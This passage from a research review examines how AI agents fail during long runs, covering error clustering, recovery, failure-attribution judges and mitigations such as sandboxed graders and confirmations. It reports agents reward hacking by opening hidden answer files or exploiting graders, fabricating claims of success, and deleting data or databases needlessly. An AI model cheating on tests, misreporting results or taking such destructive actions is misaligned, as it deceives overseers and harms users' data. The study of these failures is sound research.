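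The share of runs with no wrong steps roughly indicates how much runs differ. For the first row below, every run has the average length of 30 steps in software engineering and 31 in computer use.

| Runs with no wrong step | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if every run follows the same chain | 40% | 18% |
| Predicted if runs are either bad throughout or free of errors | 88% | 81% |
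| Actual share in the labelled runs | 54% | 55% |

The actual shares lie between the two predictions. Differences in run length would raise the figures in the first row, but for the chain to predict 55% in computer use, every run would have to last only about 11 steps. Some runs therefore seem more prone to errors than others. Mistakes may also cause further mistakes, but the actual shares don't prove this, since a mixture of good, mediocre and bad runs could match them too.

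The labelling may have exaggerated the clusters. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supplied some of the step labels. For each failed run, its annotators worked backwards from the failing test, asking which earlier decision had led to each error. Annotators who search this way are likely to find chains of errors. In successful runs, they instead marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reversed. They also marked ambiguous steps as incorrect by default. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised the labels, which may have removed some of these differences.

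Comparing several runs of the same task by the same model would remove most of the effect of task difficulty. If errors still followed errors more often than the model's average error rate on that task predicts, difficulty could not fully explain the pattern. Li and colleagues have already collected much of the material needed, with runs of each task from 15 combinations of model and scaffold.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by copying a run at some step, inserting a mistake into one copy and letting the agent continue from both. Wang, An and colleagues did something similar in their household simulation, but the errors they added didn't change the household, so the test measured only self-conditioning.

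Other studies start their tests from a controlled state. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) continues paired runs from the same point in a task and gives the agent a current, outdated or empty observation while the environment stays the same. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) takes computer-use agents off course for a limited number of steps, then measures whether they can return to a known target state. Similar tests of the steps after a mistake could show how much of the clustering the mistake itself causes.

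### Departures from the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times each. Only 22.5% of the model-task pairs had mixed results, with some runs succeeding and others failing, while 65.0% failed all three times. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 54% of pairs would have had mixed results, so difficulty clearly varied. Lee studied the 515 pairs with mixed results, in which neither the model nor the task can explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

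For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by the same family of models. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the set combined. If the usual set has three tools and a run uses all three plus one other, its adherence is 0.75. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task.

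Departures from the path also clustered within runs. After a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The calculation compares calls within the same run, so a task that is hard throughout cannot produce this result. This makes it the best evidence here that clustering is more than a difference between easy and hard tasks. But an unusual call is not necessarily a mistake. For example, an agent may have a good reason to read ten web pages in a row with an unusual tool, which would count as ten unusual calls.

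Lee also concludes that failure develops gradually rather than through one early wrong turn, because the difference in adherence became statistically significant only late in the run.

| Share of the run completed | Difference in adherence between successful and failed runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The difference hardly changed between 25% and 75% of the run, although only the 75% figure was statistically significant. Most of the increase came in the last quarter, when successful agents write their results and declare the task finished. Stuck agents may never call the tools for those steps, so part of the late difference could be a result of failure rather than its cause. The measure also ignores what the agent does with a tool, so an agent that reads the right file at step 3 but misunderstands it still counts as being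 on the usual path.

In one of Lee's own examples, the agent seems to go wrong suddenly. The model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub. A successful and a failed run made the same first five choices. The successful run finished at step 6, while the failed one fetched a web page in a different format, made 32 more unusual calls and never wrote the required file.

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful ones do, which nobody has tested.

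### Inherited errors and recovery

For the coding and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes as either fresh or the result of an earlier mistake. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. A second model's classifications agreed moderately well with the first's (0.64, corrected for chance).

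Agents can make as many fresh mistakes late in a run as early on, even as the fresh share falls, because the total number of mistakes rises from one third of the run to the next. If the first third contained 100 mistakes and the last 150, both would contain about 58 fresh ones. Some decline in the share is also inevitable, because an agent's first mistake can't result from an earlier one.

First mistakes also tend to be of different types from later ones. Reasoning and planning errors account for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, account for 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. A supervisor who looks for rejected commands will therefore often find the consequences of a mistake the agent made several steps earlier.

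Whether a first mistake ruins the run depends heavily on the domain. Here, a run recovers if it solves the task despite the mistake.

| | Software engineering | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a first mistake | 259 | 829 | 38 |
| Share of these that solved the task | 72% | 19% | 5% |

The figure for science is only two runs, inferred from other published shares. Across all three domains, 30.5% of runs with a mistake recovered, but this average mostly reflects the large number of terminal runs.

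Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent can run tests to check whether its repair is right, whereas a terminal task may offer no such check. Coding agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases but usually solved the task, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs and still failed. Within each of these two domains, recovery rates differed by at most two percentage points between agents that noticed their mistake and those that did not.

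The explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the amount of feedback on the same task. The terminal tasks may also have been harder, or their mistakes more serious. Flawed terminal runs averaged 7.5 wrong steps, compared with 2.8 for flawed coding runs.

Allowing an agent more steps seldom turns a failed run into a successful one. Li and colleagues found that raising the step limit from 40 to 150 or more increased Claude Sonnet 4's success rate only from 38.0% to 41.7%, while GPT-5's stayed at 47.1%. Small models also correct few of their errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made an explicit error in 79% of runs on one test of tool use and 96% on another. According to a language-model judge, it later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the flawed runs.

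### Failures without a wrong step

The transition rates and recovery figures leave out many failures. Rahman and colleagues' published shares imply the following approximate division of the 2,518 runs.

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake marked | 343 | 780 |
| No step marked wrong | 800 | 588 |

The 588 runs in the last cell are the 43% of failures that Rahman and colleagues describe as building up gradually. The labels show only that the annotators marked no step as wrong. Some of these runs may contain a mistake the annotators missed. In others, the agent may have failed by leaving something out, such as a check, without making any individually wrong decision.

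These runs also affect the finding that 84.1% of failed coding and terminal runs end on a step that looks correct, because a run with no wrong steps necessarily ends on a correct one. Half of the failed software-engineering runs and 43% of the failed computer-use runs have no wrong steps. Among failed runs with a marked mistake, the share ending on a correct step works out to about 41% in software engineering and 78% in computer use. A reviewer who checks only the last step would still miss many mistakes, especially in computer use.

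### Actions that change the environment

The type of action may predict failure better than its position in the run. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates "mutating" actions, which change the environment, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, from actions that only gather information. Mutating actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps on a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop.

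For each run, the researchers counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind the agent took than a correct reference solution contained. They then estimated how each difference of one action changed the odds of success. The table converts their estimates into the success rate of an agent that would otherwise succeed half the time.

| Model and setting | One mutating action too many or too few | One other action too many or too few |
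|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5, airline | 12% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, shop | 31% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 8% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shop | 7% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 4% | 45% |

Much of this contrast arises because the benchmark defines success by whether the database ends up in the right state. An extra refund usually makes the agent fail, while an extra search leaves the database unchanged. The count also can't show where the error began. An agent may issue a wrong refund because it misread the customer's order several steps earlier. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* similarly found that the decisive step was usually one where the agent was only reading.

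Mutating actions are nevertheless a practical place for a check, because they are few and easy to recognise. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that asks the user to confirm each one, repeats the relevant rules beforehand and removes old material from the context. With it, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose by a relative 28% on the airline tasks, 11% on the shop tasks and 7% on a coding benchmark. These gains come from all three measures together, so they don't show how much the confirmations contributed. The confirmations also came from a simulated user, and a real customer might approve a wrong action without reading it carefully.

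A check before such actions could also prevent harm that task scores don't measure. Rahman and colleagues used language models to look for unsafe actions in all runs, including successful ones. The main judge found 65, of which 19 overwrote files, 17 deleted data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

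Irreversible destructive actions were rare, occurring in 3 to 14 solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%), depending on the judge. But 54% of the 65 unsafe actions occurred at steps that annotators had labelled correct, because the labels concern progress on the task. An evaluator who reused these labels to measure safety would therefore miss more than half of the unsafe actions.

Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were short of space or other resources. These counts don't show whether the risk of an unsafe action rises with the number of steps or only with such shortages.

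### Finding the first mistake automatically

Rahman and colleagues also asked six large language models to find the first mistake in TRAVERSE runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software engineering, finding the exact step 26.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best in computer use, at 32.3%. Allowing an error of up to three steps raised the best results to 48.7% and 54.2%. In the science runs, which were much shorter, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63.2% of the time.

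Even on the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a run contained any mistake, the best judges scored only slightly higher than they would have by flagging every run. The study uses F1, which combines the share of flawed runs that a judge catches with the share of flagged runs that are actually flawed. In computer use, the best score was 88.2%, but flagging every run would score 85.7% because 75% of the runs contained a mistake. In software engineering, the best judge scored 69.9%, compared with 67.5% for flagging every run.

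The judges also made opposite kinds of error. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of flawed runs, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. The rate of flawed runs that an evaluation reports could therefore vary widely depending on which of these models it uses as the judge.

The researchers then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Scout first learned from explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash, which had been shown the correct labels, and then practised judging runs itself. To calculate the step score used in training, the researchers multiplied Scout's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong steps, so calling every step in a flawed run correct scored zero. Averaging the two accuracies would have given that strategy 50%. On 258 runs kept out of training, Scout located first mistakes better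 than the much larger models.

Scout can also help choose between several attempts at a task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the attempt that Scout rated highest gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro was about five tasks. On a set of 500 coding tasks, the success rate with Scout was 78.0%, or only about three more tasks solved than with Gemini 3 Flash.

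This method compares finished attempts and discards the worse ones. It requires recognising a good run, which is possible without knowing where a bad one went wrong. It doesn't test whether an agent would recover if Scout pointed out its first mistake during the run. That would be worth testing, because agents in these runs recovered about equally often whether or not they noticed the mistake themselves.

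## When agents cheat or take harmful actions during a run

Task errors tend to begin early in a run, but cheating seems to begin later. In a collection of runs annotated for cheating, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through. Part of the difference may come from measuring position relative to the length of the run, because an agent that cheats can finish sooner, which makes the attempt look late.

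Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The agent scores well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

### Cheating in 456 annotated runs

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examines 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each run and marked where the agent first looked for a weakness, first tried to exploit it and first succeeded. They found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs. In one task, agents had to work out which records belonged to the same customer. One agent built a matching method from the data and another copied the answers it found online, and both got the same score.

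The table compares the timing of cheating with the timing of task errors in two earlier studies.

| Event | Median relative position | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of a task failure | 0.18 | 88 failed runs by teams of agents |
| Decisive error, located by replaying runs | 0.28 | 47 failed coding runs |
| First attempt to cheat | 0.60 | 314 runs with reward hacking |
| First success at cheating | 0.76 | Successful attempts only |

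The comparison is rough because the agents, tasks and kinds of event differ. A task failure often originates in a misreading that leads to a wrong action several steps later, whereas an attempt to cheat is already an action. Zheng and colleagues found that agents began looking for weaknesses early, so the cheating may originate well before 0.60.

The second median leaves out failed attempts, so, as with task errors, the gap between the two medians does not measure a typical delay. In roughly a fifth of the 419 episodes of cheating, the attempt could not have worked because the agent relied on a weakness that the grading program did not have. Repeated cheating may also have raised the medians, since 80 runs contained more than one episode.

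The collection can't show how often agents cheat in general, because Zheng and colleagues assembled it to study reward hacking and included exploits that people deliberately elicited. An agent told to look for exploits has little reason to try honest work first, so these runs may have made the median earlier than it would be in ordinary use.

### Cheating can shorten the run

If the risk of cheating were the same at every step, the median first attempt would fall in the first half of the run. The median is instead 0.60 of the way through, which suggests either that the risk rises during a run or that cheating makes the run end sooner.

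Suppose a task takes 50 steps when the agent works honestly. An agent that first tries to cheat at step 15 is 30% of the way through the task. If the exploit lets it finish at step 25, the attempt's relative position is 0.60. A constant risk of about 3.6% per step would put the median first attempt at step 15. If every run then ended ten steps after the attempt, the median relative position would be 0.60 even though every step carried the same risk.

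Agents that cheat seem to use less effort. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploit attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs of the same task. The difference in steps is probably smaller, because the model rereads its context at every step, so later steps tend to use more tokens. In *BenchShield*, the median exploit succeeded 76% of the way through the run, which implies that many agents kept working for some time afterward.

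Dividing the step number of the first cheating attempt by the length of a typical honest run on the same task would remove this distortion. Zheng and colleagues have some of the data needed for this, since they matched cheating runs with honest ones for part of their evaluation.

### Finding an opportunity

An agent can't exploit a weakness until it has found one, and searching takes time. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, using games in which the agent could also browse a simulated file system. They hid the answer in one of the files, and a program recorded a hack whenever the agent opened that file. This shows exactly when each hack happened, but not whether the agent meant to cheat or was just looking around. The game's instructions did not forbid reading other files.

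In one experiment, agents played Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, in series of ten games, with a memory of earlier games in the series. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 series each. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before their first hack. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this experiment.

An agent's first hack can come several games into a series even if the agent hasn't become more willing to cheat. If an agent had a 20% chance of finding the file in each game, about half of the series would contain a hack by the third game, and 11% would still have none after the tenth.

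Once an agent had hacked, it almost always hacked again in later games. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but the agent may simply have remembered where to find the answer. In one reasoning excerpt, Gemini considered whether the approach from the previous game would work again. Moving the file containing the answer between games would help show whether the agent was relying on memory or had become more willing to cheat. Under either explanation, a first hack strongly predicts hacking in later games. Ordinary mistakes in coding and terminal runs were less persistent, and spells of errors lasted about two steps on average.

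The researchers also varied how hard the file was to find. At the easiest level the prompt gave its location, and at the hardest they encrypted it and hid it among many other files. Hacks became less common as the difficulty increased. Qwen and Kimi opened the file in every run at the easiest level and in no run at the harder levels. This supports the idea that agents cheat late partly because they first have to discover how, although opening a file whose location is in the prompt is weak evidence of cheating.

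### After honest work fails

Agents may also cheat after they fail at the task or decide that it is too hard. Desai and colleagues tested agents on 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. A language model audited 1,300 runs and found exploit-like actions in 13.8%. In 10.2% of runs, the agent submitted work that contained an exploit, and the benchmark's checks caught every one that the audit identified. In the other 47 runs with exploit-like actions, the agent did not submit a clear exploit, so an audit of the final work alone could have missed those actions.

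Desai and colleagues do not report the typical timing of these attempts, but they give the step at which three agents changed course:

| Project | Model | Change of course | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting Kubernetes, a system for running applications on many machines | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About step 25 | The agent decided that the job was infeasible |
| Building a C compiler | GPT-5.5 | About step 513 | The agent abandoned part of the required language support |
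| Extending a program that runs WebAssembly code | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Step 1505 | The agent had done substantial honest work |

Cheating began at very different step numbers in these examples, which were selected and so don't show when it usually begins. In at least two cases, the agent gave up on honest work before it cheated. The first agent gave up after judging how big the job was, long before it could have tried everything. Fabricated claims of success in failed terminal runs followed a similar pattern, typically beginning at lock-in.

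When Roth and colleagues made three single-player games harder, for example by cutting the number of Wordle guesses from six to two, the rate of cheating rose for most models and games. But each run was a single game, and the published rates don't show whether agents cheated after failing or as soon as they read the rules.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) made office-style data and programming tasks harder without changing the exploits available. Cheating increased for all 13 models, and the average rate rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. For o3 it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%. Thaman concludes that cheating becomes attractive when honest work is complicated enough relative to the shortcut.

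The number of steps could also explain this result. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. If an agent had the same small chance of cheating at every call, doubling the number of calls would roughly double the share of runs with cheating. Comparing the rate per call at the same points in both versions would help show whether agents were more tempted to cheat on the hard tasks or had more chances to.

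Thaman also joined tasks into chains and found that cheating rose sharply when a chain reached five tasks. The fifth task was the first whose results agents could not check, because the grader used hidden data or measurements. This suggests that cheating may depend on the kind of task an agent reaches rather than the number of steps it has taken. But the study compared chains of different lengths and doesn't show where in a five-task chain agents cheated. The result also rests on few cases. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, and the average cheating rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five of the 65 chains.

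### A growing context

The growing context may also explain why agents cheat late in a run. In the Wordle series, each new game added text to the context and gave the agent another chance to explore. To separate these effects, researchers could add harmless text before the first game and see whether cheating starts sooner.

Agents could also become more likely to cheat later in a run if a growing context weakens a rule against cheating or compaction deletes it. When Roth and colleagues explicitly prohibited hacking, all five models hacked less often, though the prohibition did not eliminate it. But a weakened or deleted rule can't be the only cause, because the agents that cheated on ProgramBench started before their first compaction, and the agent rewriting Kubernetes changed course after only about 25 steps.

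### Harmful changes during repairs

Agents can also do harm while genuinely trying to complete a task. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to an hour to repair faulty online services, then checked whether the service had recovered and whether the repair was safe. Unsafe repairs included those that made changes outside the permitted limits, damaged protected data or did not survive a restart.

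Across 3,000 runs, agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they carried out every action in the reference repair, but 672 of these runs still failed, 329 of them on a safety check. Fu and colleagues describe the 329 as agents undoing their own success. That description fits 38 runs in which the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far. In the most common case, with 145 runs, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, so the repair could have been faulty from the start.

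Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Some of the extra changes probably did damage, but agents also have more reason to continue when the service has not recovered, so the comparison can't show how many failures stopping earlier would have prevented.

Damage after a correct repair comes late in the run, even if little time has passed. Suppose an agent with a one-hour limit completes the repair at minute 4, makes a harmful change that breaks a limit at minute 6 and finishes at minute 8. The harmful change has a relative position of 0.75, but only a tenth of the allotted time has passed. Many of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found also came late.

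The apparent timing of cheating also depends on what counts as an attempt. Fu and colleagues had four language models look for reward hacking in the same 2,272 repair runs, and the share of runs flagged ranged from 15% to 68%, depending on the model. Cheating will appear to start earlier if a judge counts searching for the test's files than if it counts only using what the agent found there.

### Weaknesses that exist before the first step

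Evaluators can prevent some mid-run cheating before the run begins, because the weakness an agent exploits has usually been there from the start. Thaman tested this by restricting agents' access to files, protecting the grading process and checking intermediate steps. The share of runs with cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Zheng and colleagues estimated which safeguards would have blocked the exploits in their collection. For four of their seven categories of weakness, running the grading program in a separate environment would have blocked the exploit in 82% to 95% of affected tasks. It would not have helped when a grader treated an error as success, or when the test accepted work that did not meet the task's real purpose. The estimate is less direct than Thaman's experiment, because an agent blocked from using one exploit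 may look for another.

If a weakness remains, evaluators also need to know whether an agent used it, since an agent can also complete the task honestly. In a test on 144 runs, Zheng and colleagues recorded events outside the agent's transcript, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. Their system reached a verdict on 126 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. A language model that had only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time.

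## How reliably a failure can be traced to a step

Anyone who says that a run went wrong at step 7 has to decide what counts as going wrong and then judge which step fits that definition, and careful readers can disagree about both.

### Four labels for one run

In this constructed example, an agent has to email a client the total of last quarter's invoices, including tax. The invoices are in a confidential spreadsheet.

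| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the company's files |
| 2 | Opens the spreadsheet for the wrong quarter |
| 3 | Notices the date and opens the right one |
| 4 | Reads the column headings |
| 5 | Adds up the column that leaves out tax |
| 6 | Writes the wrong total in a draft email |
| 7 | Creates a public link to the spreadsheet so the client can check the figures |
| 8 | Adds the link to the draft |
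| 9 | Sends the email |
| 10 | Reports that the task is done |

The first wrong step is step 2, although the agent corrected it at once. The step whose correction would have saved the run is step 5, because using the right column would have given the right total. The first hazardous action is step 7, which exposes confidential data whether or not the total is right. The task became impossible to complete correctly only at step 9, because the agent could have fixed the draft any time before sending it.

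The labels of later steps also depend on convention. Rahman and colleagues judged each step on the evidence available at the time, so they might have accepted step 6. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels steps as helpful, neutral or wrong, and marks every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Under that rule, steps 6 and 9 are wrong too. The rule makes labels more consistent but produces longer spells of errors, so these spells aren't comparable with those in the coding and terminal runs.

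Even similar definitions can lead to different labels. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for the first failure from which the agents never recovered. For 44 of their runs, the public collection Who&When already had labels for the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure. The two labels matched in only 16 of those runs. In one of the others, the step marked in Who&When was a failure that the agents recovered from by switching from a web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable later, when an agent made up a file path.

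Runs often contain several errors that could explain the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined another collection of 143 runs and found that 81% had more than one marked error, with an average of four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows several valid answers for each failure.

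### What a replay can establish

Some automated methods assess a correction without trying it. In *DeFA* (2026), for example, a language model judges whether a correct action at some step would have turned failure into success. In a counterfactual replay, the researcher tests this by restoring the environment to its state just before the suspected step, substituting a correct action and letting the agent continue.

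If an agent succeeds after a researcher corrects one of its actions and restarts it from there, the run was still recoverable at that point. But this doesn't show that the original action caused the failure, because agents vary from run to run and the same agent might have succeeded if it had just tried again. The researcher therefore needs to compare the result with restarts from the same point without the correction.

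Suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of restarts without the correction and 50% with it. If the researcher runs each version once, the corrected version does better 35% of the time, worse 15% of the time, and the same the other 50%. With ten restarts of each, the standard error of the difference is 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 20-point effect. The researcher needs about 90 restarts of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

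Searching a whole run for the decisive step, rather than testing a single step, took an average of 331 restarts in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. A corrected action supplied by someone who knows the answer can also contain a hint, so the agent may do better even if its own action was harmless.

Naagarajan and Streif avoided random variation by not rerunning the agent. They used simulated customer-service tasks in which success depends only on the final state of a database. After each step of a failed run, a program checked whether the actions in a reference solution could still produce the right database. The decisive step was the first one whose change made this impossible. In the invoice example, a similar test would identify step 9, because the result depends on what the environment still allows, not on what the agent was likely to do.

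Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task could still be completed. The share depended heavily on the task. For the same agent, it was 36% in airline tasks and 2% in retail tasks. For GPT-4.1 in telecom tasks, it was 87%.

For failures without a decisive action, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. On three sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replay had confirmed the responsible step, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method improves on the best rule that doesn't read the run.

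Many of the language-model judges' wrong answers on these runs came from defining "decisive" differently. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers told a judge which definition to use, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of runs, but only to 31% on another.

### Accuracy since Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a standard test of failure attribution in which a judge reads a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method correctly identified the agent in 53.5% of runs but the step in only 14.2%.

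By October 2026, accuracy was much higher. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the two parts of the collection, one with runs of at most ten steps and the other with longer runs that average 52. The methods were not given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.1% | 5.1% |
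| Best of the three original methods, with GPT-4o | 22.2% | 13.8% |
| Best of six judging methods, with GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| Best of six judging methods, with GPT-5 | 49.2% | 25.3% |
| SOAP, with a small open model | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The test sets each contained only 63 shorter and 29 longer runs, so small differences mean little. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but newer judge models also did poorly on the coding and terminal runs in TRAVERSE, where the best one found the exact first mistake less than a third of the time.

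Ambiguous labels may account for part of the low accuracy on the longer runs. Barke and colleagues found that GPT-5 named the right step 56.3% of the time on the 16 runs where their own label matched the one in Who&When. These runs come from the same multi-agent system as the longer runs in the table. The sample is tiny and the prompts differed, but judges may do much better when people agree on the answer.

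The full benchmark from Barke and colleagues contains 115 failed runs from customer service, incident response, and web and file tasks. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, then worked backwards from the end to find the earliest failure from which the agents did not recover. This took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average.

Barke and colleagues automated the search by turning tool descriptions and company policies into rules that a program or a language model could check at each step. In one example, an agent said that 11 T-shirt options were available, and a rule checked this by counting the options in the shop's data. A judge then received a list of broken rules with the evidence for each. This improved accuracy in locating the failure by 23.6 percentage points over existing methods.

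Finding the first error in a run is harder than judging a single step, because the judge must also be right about every step before the error. In the 1,000 runs and 8,509 steps that Fan and colleagues collected, two experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. If a judge were right about 89.1% of steps and its mistakes were independent, it would correctly identify a first error 71% of the time when the error was at step 3, and 32% of the time when it was at step 10.

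High scores can also come from clues unrelated to why a run failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers insert an error into each run so that the correct step is known. In 311 runs of a household text game, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

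Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without such training. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, GPT-4.1 lost about 4 percentage points, while the trained models lost 31 to 99 because they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

In another benchmark, a simple classifier that read the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of inserted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The two kinds of error came largely from different types of task, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, accuracy on inserted errors poorly predicts accuracy on natural ones.

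### A method that learns without step labels

SOAP, the method in the last row of the accuracy table, learns from runs that are known to have failed, without labels showing where they failed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues based it on the observation that most steps in a failed run are ordinary. A language model reads each step, and SOAP averages the model's internal activations into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions along which the vectors from many failed runs lie. SOAP gives a step a high suspicion score if its vector lies only weakly along a selected group of these directions.

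This score often identifies a consequence instead of the cause. In one run, an agent submitted faulty code at step 1, and an error message appeared at step 2. The error message got the highest score. To correct for this, SOAP measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step while reading a later one. The final score of step i is

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the step's own suspicion score and Bᵢ is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much they depend on step i. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the correction moved the highest score to the faulty code at step 1.

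The correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the shorter runs but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the longer ones. A simple penalty for late steps reached at most 40.7% on the shorter runs, so most of the gain there came from tracing dependencies rather than from favoring early steps.

SOAP still needs some step labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ and the group of directions. When they replaced the learned directions with random ones and chose the settings again, accuracy was still 33.3% on the shorter runs and 25.3% on the longer ones. Much of the method's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the directions it learns from the unlabelled failures.

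SOAP can also give a reviewer a shortlist. The decisive step was among its five most suspicious steps in 51% of the longer runs.

### Labelling the first hazardous action

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses step labels to test a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The paper defines the first hazard step as the earliest step whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if carried out. An action that merely looks sensitive or suspicious doesn't count.

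Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link to it. If the first two actions are routine, the hazard begins with the link, but a reviewer looking for the cause might choose an earlier step, such as the one where the agent misread who was allowed to see the file.

Lin and colleagues used four benchmarks. One already had step labels, which they checked and kept. For the other three, they generated draft labels with GPT-5.1, had two people review them independently, and resolved disagreements.

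| Benchmark | Reviewers chose the same step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 88.1% | 95.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 84.9% | 92.3% |
| ASSE-Security | 79.6% | 89.6% |

The reviewers' agreement is far above the 40.3% exact agreement on the original error in LongRCA Bench, where the runs are much longer. A hazardous action is often visible in the record, while the origin of a mistake may be a misunderstanding that the agent never wrote down. The reviewers also started from the same draft labels, which probably raised their agreement.

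If the record did not show clearly where the hazard began, Lin and colleagues still counted the run as unsafe but left it out of their timing measures. This avoids false precision, but it probably excludes many cases in which harm built up gradually. Their timing results therefore describe only hazards with a clear starting point. The timing measures also leave out safe runs, which have no first hazard step.

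### Errors in one run and errors across many

A judge that is often wrong about individual runs can still estimate the average position of a failure fairly accurately across many runs, if its early and late errors balance out. Suppose a judge finds the exact step in 30% of 1,000 runs and misses by eight steps in the rest, half the time too early and half too late. Its average would typically be wrong by only about 0.2 steps. If every miss were eight steps too late, the average would be 5.6 steps too late, and judging more runs would not reduce the error. That error is nearly as large as the seven-step difference between the median positions of the first mistake in terminal and coding runs.

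Even unbiased errors in locating failures blur a histogram of their positions. A sharp rise in violations just after a compaction would spread over the steps on both sides and could look like gradual drift. Errors also can't be symmetrical near the ends of a run, because a judge that misplaces a failure from step 1 can only assign it to a later step.

Xu and Gao measured the bias directly in the 311 household-game runs, each of which had 30 steps and one inserted error.

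| Judge's answer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
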